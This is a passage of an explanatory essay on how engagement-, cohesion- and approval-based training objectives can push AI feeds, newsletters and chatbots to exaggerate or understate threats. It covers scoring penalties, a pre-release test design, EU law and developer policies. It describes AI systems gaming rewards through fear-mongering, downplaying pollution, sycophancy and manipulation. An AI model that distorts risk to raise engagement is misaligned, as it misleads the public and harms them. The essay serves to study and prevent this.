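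The system can still exploit alarm that it didn't cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The short route earns 10 points and the long one earns 1, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river. A program with a path-specific objective takes the long route, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short one. In the same way, a feed with such an objective would still show alarming posts to users whom a real attack had already frightened.

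They also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. It slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because the simulation made people more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them. Removing the incentive is enough only if beliefs are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, but Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, in which X's feed shifted political opinions within seven weeks, gives some reason to doubt this.

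The objective is also hard to calculate. The developer needs to know how someone would have responded to a series of alarming posts if they had stayed calm, which nobody can observe. When the series has more than one step, experiments can't estimate this response without further assumptions, so the developer has to rely on a simulation of users.

A flood warning works by changing what people believe about the flood. Training that ignores every gain from changing that belief gives the system no incentive to warn anyone. The method therefore suits news feeds and companion chatbots better than public warning systems.

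### Warning people about real threats

A developer can penalize a system for exaggerating threats by comparing the risk stated in each message with an independent estimate. The penalty covers only the exaggeration, because penalizing all talk of danger would suppress warnings that people need about real threats. One measure of exaggeration is how many times the estimate has to double to reach the stated figure. If the estimated risk of burglary is 2% and a newsletter gives it as 16%, that is three doublings (4%, 8%, 16%).

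The table compares two penalties on a town newsletter. One takes off 3 points for any mention of a threat, and the other takes off 2 points per doubling.

| Issue | Estimated risk | Stated risk | Readers' rating | Score, all threats penalized | Score, excess penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthdays | none | none | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Accurate burglary report | 2% | 2% | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Exaggerated burglary report | 2% | 16% | 7 | 4 | 1 |
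| Accurate flood warning | 40% | 40% | 5 | 2 | 5 |

If the objective penalizes all threats, the accurate flood warning ranks below the birthdays and the exaggerated report stays in first place. Penalizing only the exaggeration puts the accurate warning first. In this example, each doubling of the stated risk adds 1 point to the readers' rating but brings a 2-point penalty, so even small exaggerations lower the score. A newsletter that doubles the stated risk to 4% would get a rating of 5 and a score of 3, compared with a score of 4 for the accurate warning.

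An invented danger has an estimated risk of zero, and doubling zero still gives zero, so the developer could count doublings from a minimum such as 0.1%. Claiming a 16% risk would then count as about 7.3 doublings and carry a penalty of nearly 15 points.

Many alarming messages don't contain a number. To score those, the developer could ask a sample of readers to estimate the risk before and after reading. If forty stories in a feed raise their estimate of the burglary risk from 2% to 8%, the system is penalized for two doublings, even though every story was accurate. If a warning raises residents' estimate of the flood risk from 10% to 40%, the system receives no penalty, because the new estimate is closer to what the evidence supports.

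A system can be rewarded for understating a danger too. A chatbot for a seaside resort might get more bookings by playing down pollution, so its developer should also penalize it for presenting a risk as half its actual size.

The hardest part is deciding who makes the estimate. A government could set it low to silence critics, or high to justify its own warnings. Early in an epidemic, even the best available estimate may be far too low, and a system that followed it would warn people too late. The developer could instead use a range, such as 1% to 8%, and penalize only claims outside it. This would permit stronger early warnings, but it would also let a system use 8% every time. For questions such as whether a foreign government plans to invade, reasonable estimates may differ so much that the range excludes very few claims. The developer could then at least require the message to include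 the range.

### Testing for exaggeration before release

A developer can measure whether an objective encourages exaggeration before releasing a system. Barclay and Benard's game could be one test, but a developer would also want one that more closely resembles the real product.

The developer would first write several hundred evidence files, each about one danger to a fictional town. Some dangers would come from people and others from nature, with estimated risks of 0%, 2%, 10% or 40%. The 0% files would help catch invented threats. Copies of the same model would then write messages based on the files. One copy would be rewarded for how united readers feel, another for clicks and replies, and another for how many readers do what the message recommends. A comparison copy would get random rewards.

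At regular points during training, every copy would write about the same set of files, all excluded from its training. The developer would record the risk stated in each message and the risk people perceive after reading it. Because the files never change, a steady rise in stated risk can't reflect an increase in actual danger. If the comparison copy shows no such rise, the reward is the likely cause.

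If stated risks typically vary by about one doubling from message to message, the developer would need about 400 messages from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of 0.2 doublings, which is equivalent to stating a 10% risk as 11.5%.

Earlier experiments suggest some precautions:

- The model shouldn't check its own messages. Wei and colleagues found that their models became worse at recognizing fabricated claims as training went on, and did worse still when questioned in the role of prosecutor.
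- The developer should report results for anxious or isolated readers separately, since Williams and colleagues' model misled only the 2% of users who were easy to influence.
- The test should use the strongest version of the system. Krueger and colleagues' recommender caused extra drift only once it was more than 60% accurate.

If stated risk rises, the developer can repeat the training with each remedy and measure how much less persuasive the system becomes when the remedy prevents the rise.

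### What the law requires

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the distortion impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

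Harm to other people counts, so the ban could protect farm workers who never use the system that accuses them. According to the Act's preamble, the company needn't have intended the harm. But the thresholds exclude much of what an engagement or cohesion score might encourage. A newsletter that makes staff slightly too afraid of a rival probably doesn't significantly harm any of them. A feed could slightly shift millions of people's sense of danger without anyone being able to identify a decision it changed.

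The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks to public debate, elections, public security and fundamental rights. They have to consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and pay for independent audits. They must also offer at least one version of their feed that isn't based on profiling the user.

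The law doesn't forbid ranking by engagement or require platforms to compare users' sense of danger with the evidence, so a platform could carry out its assessment every year without ever making that comparison. The systemic-risk duties also don't apply to smaller services or to a company's internal newsletter.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rules out using them for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". It also forbids models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other model providers as a goal of their own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment not to optimize responses for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

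The word "non-beneficial" lets OpenAI judge which time is well spent. The commitment doesn't mention approval ratings, which OpenAI used to train the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The rule on revenue names model providers, so it doesn't clearly cover a business that uses OpenAI's models to increase its own sales or engagement. Users can override the default of truthfulness with explicit instructions. This makes sense for fiction, but it could also help someone write a false warning to send to others, unless the rule against manipulation prevents it.

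Anthropic's rules for its general-purpose Claude models are stricter about honesty. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) says that Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the user's interest, and that it should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. It also rules out creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements, which would cover a one-sided list of burglaries. Claude may appeal to emotions only in ways that are accurate and relevant, so it may appeal to fear when warning people about a real flood.

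These honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts. Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay at a user's request, even if the essay doesn't reflect its own views. Whether it should write an alarming speech about immigrants depends on its rules about harm. Under those rules, Claude gives weight to the interests of people outside the conversation but has to judge how to balance them against the user's. Some of Anthropic's specialized models also don't fully fit the document.

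Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish, and OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach a model to break them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules. Both models are now well out of date, but the same method could test current ones. A test of single replies would still miss a model that exaggerates each danger only slightly, so the developer would also need to compare stated risks with the evidence across many messages.
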